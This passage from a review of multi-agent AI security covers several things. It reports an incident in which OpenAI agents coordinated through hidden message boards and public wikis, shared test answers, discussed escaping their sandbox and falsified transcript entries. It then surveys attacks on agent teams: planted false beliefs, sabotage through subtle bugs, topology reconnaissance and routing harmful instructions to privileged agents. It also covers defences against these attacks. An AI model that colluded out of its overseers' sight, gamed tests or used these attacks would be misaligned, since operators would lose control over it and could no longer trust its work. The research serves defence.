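The July 12 exit removed both the coordinators and the group's large membership, so it does not show which of the two the group depended on. The board survived because its messages were stored in the repository. A later wave of agents found it and adopted the earlier agents' signing scheme. Agents could therefore influence one another without running at the same time, and stopping one group left its discoveries available to the next.

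OpenAI did not detect the activity until July 19, when a security alert about unusual credential use led it to begin stopping the runs. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

### How far the investigation can be relied on

OpenAI chose the period for the outside investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed to its seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation did not cover the earlier boards in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's response and planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model, and almost all of their data came from July 7 or later.

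OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting.

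The final dataset was fairly complete. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts they had for the agents behind 100 randomly chosen messages and identified 99 of them. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the dataset covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. On their first two visits, they had worked with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which they later found covered only about 30% of the activity. They discovered the falsified transcript entries only after receiving the larger set on their third visit.

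A more serious weakness is that people could read only a small part of this material. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis and wrote over a thousand pages, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. The counts of participants and messages are therefore more reliable than claims about motives, and behaviour that seemed rare, such as deceiving humans, may have been more common than the searches found.

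### Message boards on public websites

On September 4, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The group had found agents posting on DSE Wiki, a German-language programming site that anyone could edit. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) identifies the authors as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

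The agents left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports a period of roughly two months. The agents used the posts to share test answers and discuss ways around their restrictions. Before they arrived, the wiki had received about 20 edits in a decade.

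The researchers could see only the agents' posts. Without access to prompts, private reasoning or OpenAI's records, they could not count agents reliably, since an agent might use several names or share one with other agents. The wiki had about five posts per name, compared with more than 50 messages per agent on the July board. The wiki agents may have stayed only briefly or changed names often.

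The purpose of the test is unclear to outsiders. Willison describes it as some sort of web research benchmark, while Ars Technica says it was probably a test of hacking ability. The link to OpenAI is better supported. Many agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, as ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports. Azure has many other customers, so the edits' origin alone would not identify OpenAI.

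More reports followed within days. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, apparently also from OpenAI, that posted messages and shared data on other sites. On September 10, volunteer researchers were still finding new sites where agents had gathered, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026).

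Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argues in Import AI (2026) that more capable agents will increasingly create their own communication systems. The rise that OpenAI measured during training is consistent with this, but it comes from one training run at one company. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. It is unknown how common these boards are, since outsiders can find only those that agents leave in public.

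## How does the shape of the network decide how far a false claim spreads?

On OpenAI's July message board, hundreds of agents came to share a false belief about the scorer that nobody had planted. An attacker who controls one agent can plant such a belief. Whether other agents adopt it depends partly on the controlled agent's position in the topology, and a model from sociology can be used to calculate how much that position matters.

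### A model of stubborn agents

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen described how people revise their opinions in a group when each remains partly attached to the view they started with. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply their model to language-model agents. In its simplest form, the model is

$$x(t+1) = \Lambda W x(t) + (I - \Lambda)\,x(0)$$

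The vector $x(t)$ lists every agent's opinion after round $t$, and $x(0)$ lists the opinions before any discussion. Here an opinion of 0 means the agent is certain that a claim is false, and 1 means it is certain that the claim is true. The entry $w_{ij}$ of the matrix $W$ is the share of its attention that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. Each row of $W$ adds up to 1, and $w_{ij}$ is 0 if $j$ cannot write to $i$. (The rows of $W$ are therefore receivers, whereas the rows of the adjacency matrix $A$ were senders.) $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\lambda_i$ is agent $i$'s openness to others, from 0 (never moves) to 1 (keeps nothing of its first opinion). $I$ is the identity matrix. For a single agent, the equation reads

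$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

If every agent can reach every other and at least one is somewhat stubborn, the opinions settle at fixed values. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the solution, which in this notation is

$$x(\infty) = (I - \Lambda W)^{-1}(I - \Lambda)\,x(0)$$

Each final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. An attacker wants as much of that weight as possible.

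### One attacker among five reviewers

Suppose the five reviewers discuss the false claim that the password-reset page is safe. The attacker's agent starts at 1 and never changes its value, so its $\lambda$ is 0. The four honest agents start at 0, have $\lambda = 0.8$, and give each neighbour equal weight.

Lead is the hub of the star, so the other agents hear only Lead. If the attacker controls Lead, their opinions settle at $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.80$.

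If the attacker controls Speed, a leaf of the star, Lead hears one attacker and three honest agents. Let $h$ be Lead's final opinion and $l$ that of each honest leaf. Then

$$h = 0.8\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\,l\right), \qquad l = 0.8\,h$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $h = 0.2 + 0.48h$, so $h \approx 0.385$ and $l \approx 0.308$. The honest average is $(0.385 + 3 \times 0.308)/4 \approx 0.33$.

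In a complete graph, every honest agent receives messages from the attacker and three honest agents, so $x = 0.8(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}x) = 0.2 + 0.6x$, which gives $x = 0.50$.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a team of ten.

| Attacker's position | Directed links (five agents) | Honest average after one round | Final honest average | Final honest average, ten agents |
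|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Complete graph | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Leaf of a star | 8 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Moving the attacker from a leaf of the star to its hub raises the honest agents' average by 0.47. Adding the twelve links that make the star a complete graph changes the average by less, lowering it if the attacker is at the hub and raising it if the attacker is at a leaf. The attacker's position can therefore matter more than the number of links. If the attacker is equally likely to control any of the five agents, the star averages 0.42, slightly better than the complete graph.

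The topology limits the damage only because honest agents keep some of their initial judgement. With $\lambda = 1$, every honest agent ends at 1 in all three cases, and the shape of the network determines only how long that takes.

### How well real agents fit the model

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on teams built from six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the much smaller Ministral 14B. The agents discussed 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense and 100 about choosing a software tool. They discussed each question for ten rounds, and in each round they reported how likely they thought each answer was. The attacker's agent received a wrong answer to defend as its own.

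When Abedini and colleagues fitted the model to all ten rounds, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported beliefs ($R^2$ from 0.851 to 0.982). When they fitted it only to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, $R^2$ ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Ministral had the worst fit in both tests.

These figures probably overstate how naturally agents behave this way. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that repeated the opinions from round 7 might also have done well. The agents never saw the equation, but their prompts partly prescribed the averaging it describes. Highly agreeable agents were instructed to shift their beliefs by 70–80% toward a peer who offered any reasoning, and moderately agreeable ones by 30–40% when a peer exposed a real gap.

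The ranking of attacker positions is a more independent result, because the prompts did not mention topology. ASR was measured in teams of six agents, as the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions the team got right without an attacker. The average ASR was 0.65 when the attacker was at the hub, 0.33 in a complete graph and 0.24 when the attacker was at a leaf, which is the order the model predicts.

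### What gives an attacker more influence

The version of the model that Abedini and colleagues use has one more parameter, $\alpha$, which is the weight an agent gives to its own current opinion before it listens to others. With $\gamma = 1 - \lambda$ for stubbornness, an honest agent's long-run susceptibility is

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1 - (1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

In the example above, $\alpha$ was 0 and $\psi$ was 0.8. If the agents had also given half the weight to their current opinion ($\alpha = 0.5$), $\psi$ and the final opinion of the leaves around a hostile hub would both fall to 0.67.

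A hub attacker's influence depends only on $\psi$, because the leaves receive messages only from the hub. In the other two positions, the attacker's influence also grows if the team is smaller or if the honest agents pay it more attention, which a persuasive agent can get them to do. If the attacker in the five-agent complete graph gets half of each honest agent's attention instead of a quarter, the honest agents' average rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

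In the experiments, enlarging the team from four to eight agents generally lowered the attack success rate, but least when the attacker was at the hub. Prompts that made honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive usually helped as well. Persuasiveness gave the most consistent gains, which suggests that it matters whether honest agents argue back. Ministral remained vulnerable whatever its prompt. An agent that resists false claims by refusing to listen will also resist correct ones.

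### Weighting agents by their record

Abedini and colleagues therefore propose reducing attention to unreliable agents. The system's owner tests the agents on questions with known answers and attaches a trust score to each agent's messages. The receiving agents are told to base their decisions mainly on these scores.

One variant sets the trust scores during a warm-up of ten questions and then freezes them. Each score is the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% of the questions right has a trust score of 0.64. A second variant starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. A third combines the two. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the three attacker positions. The adaptive attacker knows when the warm-up takes place and answers correctly until it ends.

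| Attacker | Defence | Ministral 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | Random updates | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary | Warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive | Warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive | Warm-up and random updates | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

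Trust scores worked well against an ordinary attacker, except that random updates made MiniMax teams slightly worse. The frozen scores were far worse than no defence when the attacker was adaptive. For GPT-OSS, the attack success rate rose from 0.09 to 0.95, because the other agents had instructions to follow whichever agent had earned the most trust.

Abedini and colleagues conclude that the combined defence holds up against adaptive attackers. It undoes most of the damage that the warm-up causes, but three of the five models still had a higher ASR than with no defence. These results are for the worst case, in which the attacker knows about the warm-up. But the defence also needs a supply of questions with known answers that resemble the real work, and an attacker that cares about only one decision could answer all of them honestly.

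The equation also implies that reweighting should do nothing against an attacker at the hub, because the hub is each leaf's only neighbour and gets all of its attention whatever the hub's trust score. The real agents could see the score and might have discounted a distrusted hub altogether, but the averages in the table do not show whether they did.

### Faults in linear, flat and hierarchical teams

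In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied agents that make mistakes in their own work rather than stubbornly lie. They measured the quality of the team's final result instead of its members' opinions. The figures here come from the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

They compared three structures, with two existing systems for each. In a linear team, work passes in one direction from agent to agent. In a flat team, agents talk back and forth as equals. A hierarchical team has an agent above the others, such as a judge who hears two debaters.

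The experiments introduced faults in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role description so that it does its usual job but slips in errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and inserts errors into its messages, which allows precise control over the number of errors. By default, it corrupts a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message from one agent. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and all scores are out of 100.

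| Structure | Average drop | Drop with GPT-3.5 | Drop with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23.7 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Flat | 10.5 | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| Hierarchical | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The task mattered about as much as the structure. Faults lowered scores by 22.6 points in writing code, 9.9 in mathematics, 5.4 in judging which of two texts is better, and 4.7 in translation. A small error matters more in code, where one wrong operator can make a program fail every test, than in translation, where one poor word still leaves most of the score intact.

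Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchy, because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same sub-task and can reject a bad one. That explanation depends on duplicated work as much as on who reports to whom. The ranking is also less clear in the results for individual systems. When AutoInject corrupted the coding teams running on GPT-3.5, the hierarchical system AgentVerse lost 23.2 points, the same as the linear system MetaGPT. The other hierarchical system, a debate with a judge, lost 8.5. The two flat systems lost 32.9 and 30.4, so in this condition they did no better than the linear ones (23.2 and 35.3). The averages cannot isolate the effect of the topology, because each structure has only two systems and these also differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents.

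Some errors helped. In one coding conversation, a second agent asked the first to correct an obvious injected mistake, and the first also fixed a bug that was already there. But a comment that a bug had already been fixed could lead agents to accept code they would otherwise have rejected.

In the main experiments, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or a debater. Faults higher in the hierarchy did more harm. MetaGPT's coding score was 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which writes the plan the other agents follow. In AgentVerse, a faulty solver reduced the mathematics score from 28 to 20. A faulty solver and critic together reduced it to 14, and a faulty solver and planner reduced it to 12.

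### Two ways to repair the damage

Huang and colleagues then tried two defenses. The Challenger adds text to every agent's role description that allows the agent to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The table gives the coding scores of Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

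| Repair | No faults | Faults from AutoTransform | Faults from AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together, the two repairs recovered 96% of the loss from AutoTransform and 93% of the loss from AutoInject, with almost no downside when nothing was wrong. But the Inspector is a new hub that every message passes through, so an attacker who controlled it could alter anything the team exchanged.

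### Larger models sabotage better and repair better

It is hard to call a linear team inherently brittle if it scores nearly as well with a faulty member as without one. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji et al., 2026) tested such a team's brittleness more directly, using open-weight models of different sizes in a software pipeline adapted from MetaGPT. A product manager, an architect and a project manager prepare the work, and an engineer writes the code. In the sabotaged runs, the engineer is told to insert subtle bugs that look like honest mistakes.

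In the basic pipeline, a quality-assurance (QA) agent reviews the code, but its report has no effect on the result. In the corrected pipeline, the QA agent sends any report of problems to another agent, the Fixer, which can rewrite the code. All agents in a run use the same model. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that the basic pipeline solved without sabotage, and how many percentage points each version lost under sabotage.

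| Model | Solved without sabotage | Loss, basic pipeline | Loss with QA and Fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 23.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.5 | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.6 | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 62.8 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 84.1 | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.1 | 23.8 | 2.4 |

Larger models were generally better at carrying out the malicious instruction. The smallest models have few correct solutions to lose, but that does not fully explain why smaller models lost less, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 84% of the problems and lost only 2.4 points. Huang and colleagues also found a larger loss with the more capable model. With AutoTransform, their linear teams lost 17 points on GPT-3.5 and 37 on GPT-4o. The size of the loss also depends on the prompt. With MetaGPT's original role descriptions,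 the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 39.0 points instead of 53.7.

The same ability made the larger models good at repair. In one run, the 27B engineer ended a loop one step early and added a comment defending the choice. The QA agent worked out which pair of numbers the loop skipped, and the Fixer restored the line.

McAllister and colleagues examined the 19 problems on which sabotage survived correction in models of 9B or more. In 7 cases the QA agent approved the faulty code because it reasoned about the code without running it, and in one of these it invented a successful test result. In 11 cases it reported a problem, but the Fixer's version still failed. In the remaining case, the only failure of the 27B Qwen model, the QA agent found the bug, but its report happened to contain the phrase the controlling program used to recognise approval, so the Fixer never ran.

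McAllister and colleagues suggest that the weakness Huang and colleagues found in linear teams comes from a lack of correction, not from the topology. The Inspector results support this. But the corrected pipeline isn't a strict chain, despite its name. Every agent reads the output of all earlier agents, so the QA agent can compare the sabotaged code with three honest plans. If each agent read only its predecessor's output, the QA agent would not have those plans to compare.

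The result may also apply only to this form of attack. The engineer's prompt presented the bugs as a way to test the QA agent, which a model may accept more readily than an openly harmful request. The attack compromised only the engineer, and the programs were short. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found much less recovery with larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. At most 22% of attacked runs recovered, and for two of the four attack types the share was below 10% with every model.

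*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) makes the opposite prediction about scale. It argues that larger models give more persuasive reasons, defer to one another more, and end up agreeing almost completely, with hardly any correction. Both accounts could be right in their own setting, because a QA agent is asked to look for faults, while no agent in an open discussion has the job of disagreeing.

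### Why the rankings disagree

Abedini and colleagues warn that star topologies have a smaller safety margin than complete graphs, while Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies. Huang and colleagues also compared a star with a complete graph directly, using four GPT-3.5 agents on mathematics problems. The star's score fell from 36% to 30% with AutoTransform and to 28% with AutoInject, while the complete graph's score fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. The star had smaller drops, but this is thin evidence because the difference amounts to one or two of the test's 50 questions.

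The two findings are compatible if the leader of that star was honest, as Huang and colleagues' explanation implies. Abedini and colleagues also found that an attacker at a leaf does less damage than an attacker in a complete graph. By their averages, a star is safer than a complete graph as long as the attacker controls the hub less than about 22% of the time. An attacker who picks one of six agents at random gets the hub 17% of the time, but one who can choose which agent to control will get it far more often.

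The task can matter more than the choice between these topologies. *MESA* (2026) measured how often attacks on single links succeeded. In a customer-service task, the average success rate was about 35% in a chain and 10% in a densely connected mesh. In a debate task, it reached only 7%. The debating agents could all see the question and check claims themselves. Agents that receive their information only through others cannot do this, so extra links help by giving them a second source. This fits the cross-checking that Nakamura and colleagues saw in their meeting task.

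The riskiest topology also depends on the model. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) studied harmful requests to teams of browser agents, which is a different problem from false claims. With Qwen3-VL, the star had the highest harmful-task rate, at 37%, compared with 20–21% for the chain and the mesh. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the mesh was the riskiest, at 36%. With GPT-5.4, the rate never exceeded 3%, so the topology hardly mattered. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents that barely respond to bad messages have a $\psi$ near zero, so those messages have little effect from any position in the network.

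Comparisons between topologies also seldom isolate the effect of the network's shape. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that changing the topology changes the number of messages unless the experimenter fixes a budget. A complete graph carries more messages per round than a star, so a difference between them may come from the amount of discussion.

Finally, changing only the rule for choosing the team's answer can reverse a ranking. Suppose the five reviewers form a one-way chain, openness is still 0.8, and each honest agent endorses the false claim if its final opinion is above 0.5.

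| Attacker's place in the chain | Final opinions of the honest agents, in order | Result by majority vote | Result if the last agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 | Wrong, 4–1 | Right |
| Last | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Right, 4–1 | Wrong |

An attacker at the start of a chain persuades most of the team, but the claim has weakened by the time it reaches the last agent. An attacker at the end persuades no other agent, but it still controls the answer if its output is the final one. The engineer in the basic software pipeline was at the end, since no later agent could change the code. Adding the Fixer took the final decision away from the compromised agent.

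## How can an attacker discover and exploit the connections between agents?

An attacker who can choose which agent to control does best by controlling the hub, but must first find out which agent that is. Operators rarely publish their topologies, and a well-tuned one can be a trade secret. Topology inference is the attempt to reconstruct a hidden topology from messages or responses.

Researchers usually score a reconstruction by its F1. Suppose the attacker guesses that Lead exchanges messages with all four other reviewers, which is true, and that Logic also exchanges messages with Testing, which is false. Four of the five guessed links exist, so the precision is 0.8. The guess includes all four existing links, so the recall is 1. The F1 combines the two:

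$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 1}{1.8} \approx 0.89$$

### Recognising agents by how they write

*Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls one ordinary agent. In the paper's example, several universities each contribute an agent to a joint project, and one university wants to know how the others' agents are connected. The attacker knows which agents take part and has messages labelled by sender, collected from a system of its own.

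The attack works because agents with different roles write differently. A classifier trained on the labelled messages identified each message's sender from the text alone, with an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.98. The attacker runs this classifier on the messages its agent receives to identify that agent's neighbours.

WebWeaver has two ways to find the rest of the topology. In active mode, the compromised agent gets its neighbours to share messages they have received, and the program works outward from there. In passive mode, the agent requests nothing, and a diffusion model trained on complete topologies fills in the unknown entries of the adjacency matrix. The table shows the ranges across four sets of questions.

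| Mode | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1.00 | 0.77–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Passive | 0.83–0.85 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.79–0.82 |

Active mode missed some links but never reported one that did not exist. It stayed accurate as teams grew from 5 to 20 agents. It also still worked when the honest agents used Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content. In that setting, its F1 was 0.72 to 1.00 when the attacker adapted its requests to the filter and 0.56 to 0.69 when the attacker did not.

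Passive mode is harder to notice, but much of the topology it infers is an educated guess. An attacker who controls Speed in the star receives messages only from Lead. The attacker then has to infer from similar teams whether Logic and Testing are linked, so the method should do worse on an unusual topology.

Access to labelled messages is the most demanding assumption. Xiong and colleagues collected dialogues under known topologies and used them for both training and inference. An attacker encountering the agents for the first time would not have comparable data, though one that had worked with them before might. The agents also ran on small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, whose writing may be easier or harder to tell apart than that of larger models.

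### Asking from outside

Earlier attacks relied on asking agents directly about their connections. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes queries that get each agent to name itself and the agent before it. This attack is easy to block. When Xiong and colleagues filtered agents' identifiers out of the messages, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, but WebWeaver, which does not need identifiers, still worked.

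The attack in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also relies on agents describing themselves when asked. The attacker can only send queries through the system's public interface and read the final answer. It repeatedly asks about the agents' roles and order of work, then uses a language model to reconcile the answers. Across five topologies in three frameworks, all running on GPT-4o, the F1 score for recovered links averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.89. Chains were the easiest to recover, and trees and stars were harder. The language model also fills obvious gaps with plausible links, which probably helps when the topology has a standard shape.

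Liang and colleagues conclude that keeping the topology secret gives weak protection. Their conclusion applies to systems that let agents talk freely about each other. A filter on agents' names might also block some of these questions.

A third approach does not require any agent to identify itself. In *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called CIA, whose queries induce the system to include its agents' intermediate work in the final response. CIA then looks for outputs that depend on one another. If Lead's summary develops a point that Security made, Security probably sends messages to Lead. This inference can be wrong because two unconnected agents with the same base model may also write alike. Still, in *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that CIA reached an F1 of over 0.87 when it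 had the agents' messages. GPT-5.4, given the same kind of record but no specialised method, reached over 0.62.

### Showing a false topology

Two defences are designed to mislead these attackers, under opposite assumptions about what the attacker can read. MIRAGE, by He and colleagues, is designed for an attacker who sees only the system's final responses. The agents use the real topology, but the responses point to a different one, called the phantom topology.

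Suppose Logic, Testing, Security and Speed each report to Lead, who decides. MIRAGE might present them as a chain in which Logic writes to Testing, Testing to Security, Security to Speed, and Speed to Lead. It adds hints of the three false links to the visible text and rewrites passages that would reveal the three hidden ones. He and colleagues measure the difference between the genuine links $E$ and the phantom links $E'$ as

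$$\rho = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

The two topologies share one link out of seven, so $\rho = 1 - 1/7 \approx 0.86$. The phantom topology must follow the agents' order of work and give every agent a path to the agent that decides. For five agents in a fixed order, 315 topologies meet these conditions, so an attacker who knows how MIRAGE works still cannot easily reverse it.

In teams built with G-Designer, MIRAGE kept CIA's F1 between 0.39 and 0.52. Two simpler defences, adding a protective instruction and marking off the user's input, left it at 0.56 to 0.71. But CIA's AUROC under MIRAGE was still 0.64 to 0.68, so the attack ranked real links above absent ones more often than chance would. He et al. report only minor changes in task accuracy. Phantoms that differ more from the genuine topology hide it better but reduce accuracy more.

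MIRAGE would do little against WebWeaver, because a compromised agent inside the team receives the genuine messages. *Illusion* defends against an attacker who has obtained the messages between agents, for instance through a memory leak. It adds fake links and has agents use them to send messages that fit their roles and the task. The receivers read these messages, so Cheung and colleagues select the links that seem to change the receivers' behaviour least.

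With this defence, CIA's F1 fell from over 0.87 to 0.62 and GPT-5.4's from over 0.62 to below 0.38. When the attacker tried to filter out the fake messages first, CIA's F1 dropped further, to about 0.50, because the filters also removed many genuine messages.

An attacker can still identify the hub when a defence lowers F1. Suppose Lead receives four genuine links and the defence adds three fake ones elsewhere. An attacker who believes all seven has a precision of 4/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.73, but still knows that every reviewer reports to Lead.

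Cheung and colleagues ruled out an accuracy loss of more than five percentage points from the fake links in 16 of 18 combinations of model, topology and question set. Both exceptions were star topologies answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy there fell by about 2 points, but the data did not exclude a loss of more than five. Adding three fake links used about 1,000 extra tokens (the units of text that models process), and adding six used about 2,000.

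In two chains running on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 3.4 and 4.4 points, more than chance would readily explain. The extra messages apparently helped, which seems to conflict with the claim that they leave the system's behaviour unchanged. Their effect also suggests a risk that these tests do not cover. A fake link carries real text based partly on the sender's output, so a compromised sender could use it to influence an agent it could not otherwise reach.

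The two defences' scores do not show which is better, because they were tested on different teams and against attackers with different access. Cheung and colleagues could not compare them directly because MIRAGE's code was not public.

### Why attacks on single agents stopped short

Knowing the topology matters most when the exposed agent is not the attacker's target. An agent that reads web pages is easy to reach, but often only another agent can delete files or run commands.

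Liang and colleagues show the difference between attacking single agents and attacking multi-agent systems, using two existing attacks. One steers a model toward a harmful request over several turns, and the other places deceptive pop-ups on an agent's screen. The attacks succeeded 37% to 77% of the time against single agents running on three different models, but never against three multi-agent frameworks using the same models.

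Attacks on teams had to meet a stricter test than attacks on single agents, so the 0% does not mean that the agents in a team were harder to fool. An attack on a single agent counted as a success if the agent clicked the pop-up or gave a wrong output, while an attack on a team had to cause a harmful action such as deleting a file. Attacks on single agents might also have succeeded less often under the stricter test. In the case that Liang and colleagues examined, the pop-up did influence the browsing agent, but its instruction never reached an agent that could carry it out.

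The TOMA attack uses a reconstructed topology to choose a route from the exposed agent to the privileged one. It disguises the harmful instruction as an ordinary subtask at each step, so honest agents pass it on as part of their work. The attacker does not impersonate an agent or read the messages between agents.

To compare routes, Liang and colleagues give each agent $i$ a contamination level $T_i$ between 0 and 1. At each step it rises according to

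$$T_i(t) = T_i(t-1) + \bigl(1 - T_i(t-1)\bigr)\left(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j T_j(t-1)\right)^{p}$$

where the sum covers the $n_i$ agents that write to agent $i$, and $p$ above 1 makes weak contamination count for less. If one of an agent's four sources is fully contaminated and $p = 1.4$, the agent's level after one step is $0.25^{1.4} \approx 0.14$. If it has only one source and that source is fully contaminated, the level is 1.

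Real agents reword, summarise or reject what they receive, but this formula treats a one-way chain as passing an instruction on without loss. Chains turned out to be harder to attack than stars. The formula's predictions did match which agents within a team were more affected, so it is better suited to comparing routes within a team than to comparing topologies.

### What knowledge of the topology adds

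Liang and colleagues ran TOMA in 180 configurations, 50 times each. Attacks aimed at the privileged agent succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs. Irrelevant but harmless instructions worked more often than harmful ones (61% compared with 54% on average). The choice of model made the largest difference, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most vulnerable and GPT-4o the least.

They then took away parts of the attacker's knowledge. The table gives the success rates of harmful instructions with GPT-4o, averaged over the three frameworks. In the middle column, the attacker knows the topology but takes the shortest route instead of the one selected using the contamination model.

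| Topology | Route from the model | Shortest route | No knowledge of the topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 52% | 34% | 7% |
| Tree | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Mesh | 46% | 14% | 3% |
| Ring | 44% | 45% | 5% |
| Chain | 41% | 38% | 3% |

Without the topology, the attacker spread its instruction as widely as possible from the exposed agent, and the attack rarely worked. The attacker also lacked what reconnaissance had revealed about each agent's role, so it could not tailor the instruction to that role. The difference in success therefore measures the value of the whole reconnaissance rather than the map of links alone.

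Trees, chains and rings often have only one sensible route, so the contamination model adds little. The recommended route through the mesh was longer than the shortest one but passed through more agents that could reinforce the instruction.

Liang and colleagues also attacked two widely used applications, one for research reports and one for financial trading, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%). This rate is not comparable with those above, because the attacker could revise its attempt up to ten times. An attack that works 17% of the time would succeed about as often in ten independent tries. In two of the three failures, the false content ended up in a saved file that no agent read again. In the third, the system accepted mostly numbers, which left little room for an instruction.

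The main test of TOMA used three models from 2024 and 2025. TOMA's success rates may be much lower with newer models, since the GPT-5.4 browser teams in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* rarely carried out harmful tasks.

### Blocking the route with T-Guard

Liang and colleagues propose a defence, T-Guard, that limits the actions a misled agent can trigger. It compares what an exposed agent saw with what it wrote. A mismatch lowers the agent's trust score, and the contamination model then lowers the scores of agents that depend on that agent. An agent with a low score may lose permission to change important files, read sensitive data or write to other agents.

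In a test of 1,000 runs, half of them with attacks, the component that checks exposed agents caught about 94% of hostile instructions and wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate could be a burden, because if one web page in a thousand were hostile, the component would raise more than 30 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Liang and colleagues report that the complete T-Guard system blocked 94.8% of attacks, but more than half of all attacks failed even without it. T-Guard cut the average success rate from 48.4% to 5.2%, stopping roughly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It did best in the mesh (2.6% still succeeded) and worst in the ring (8.2%).

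| Load | Loss of throughput | Extra processor load | Extra memory | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 queries per second | 8.2% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 31 ms |
| 50 queries per second | 11.2% | 10.5% | 17.3% | 58 ms |

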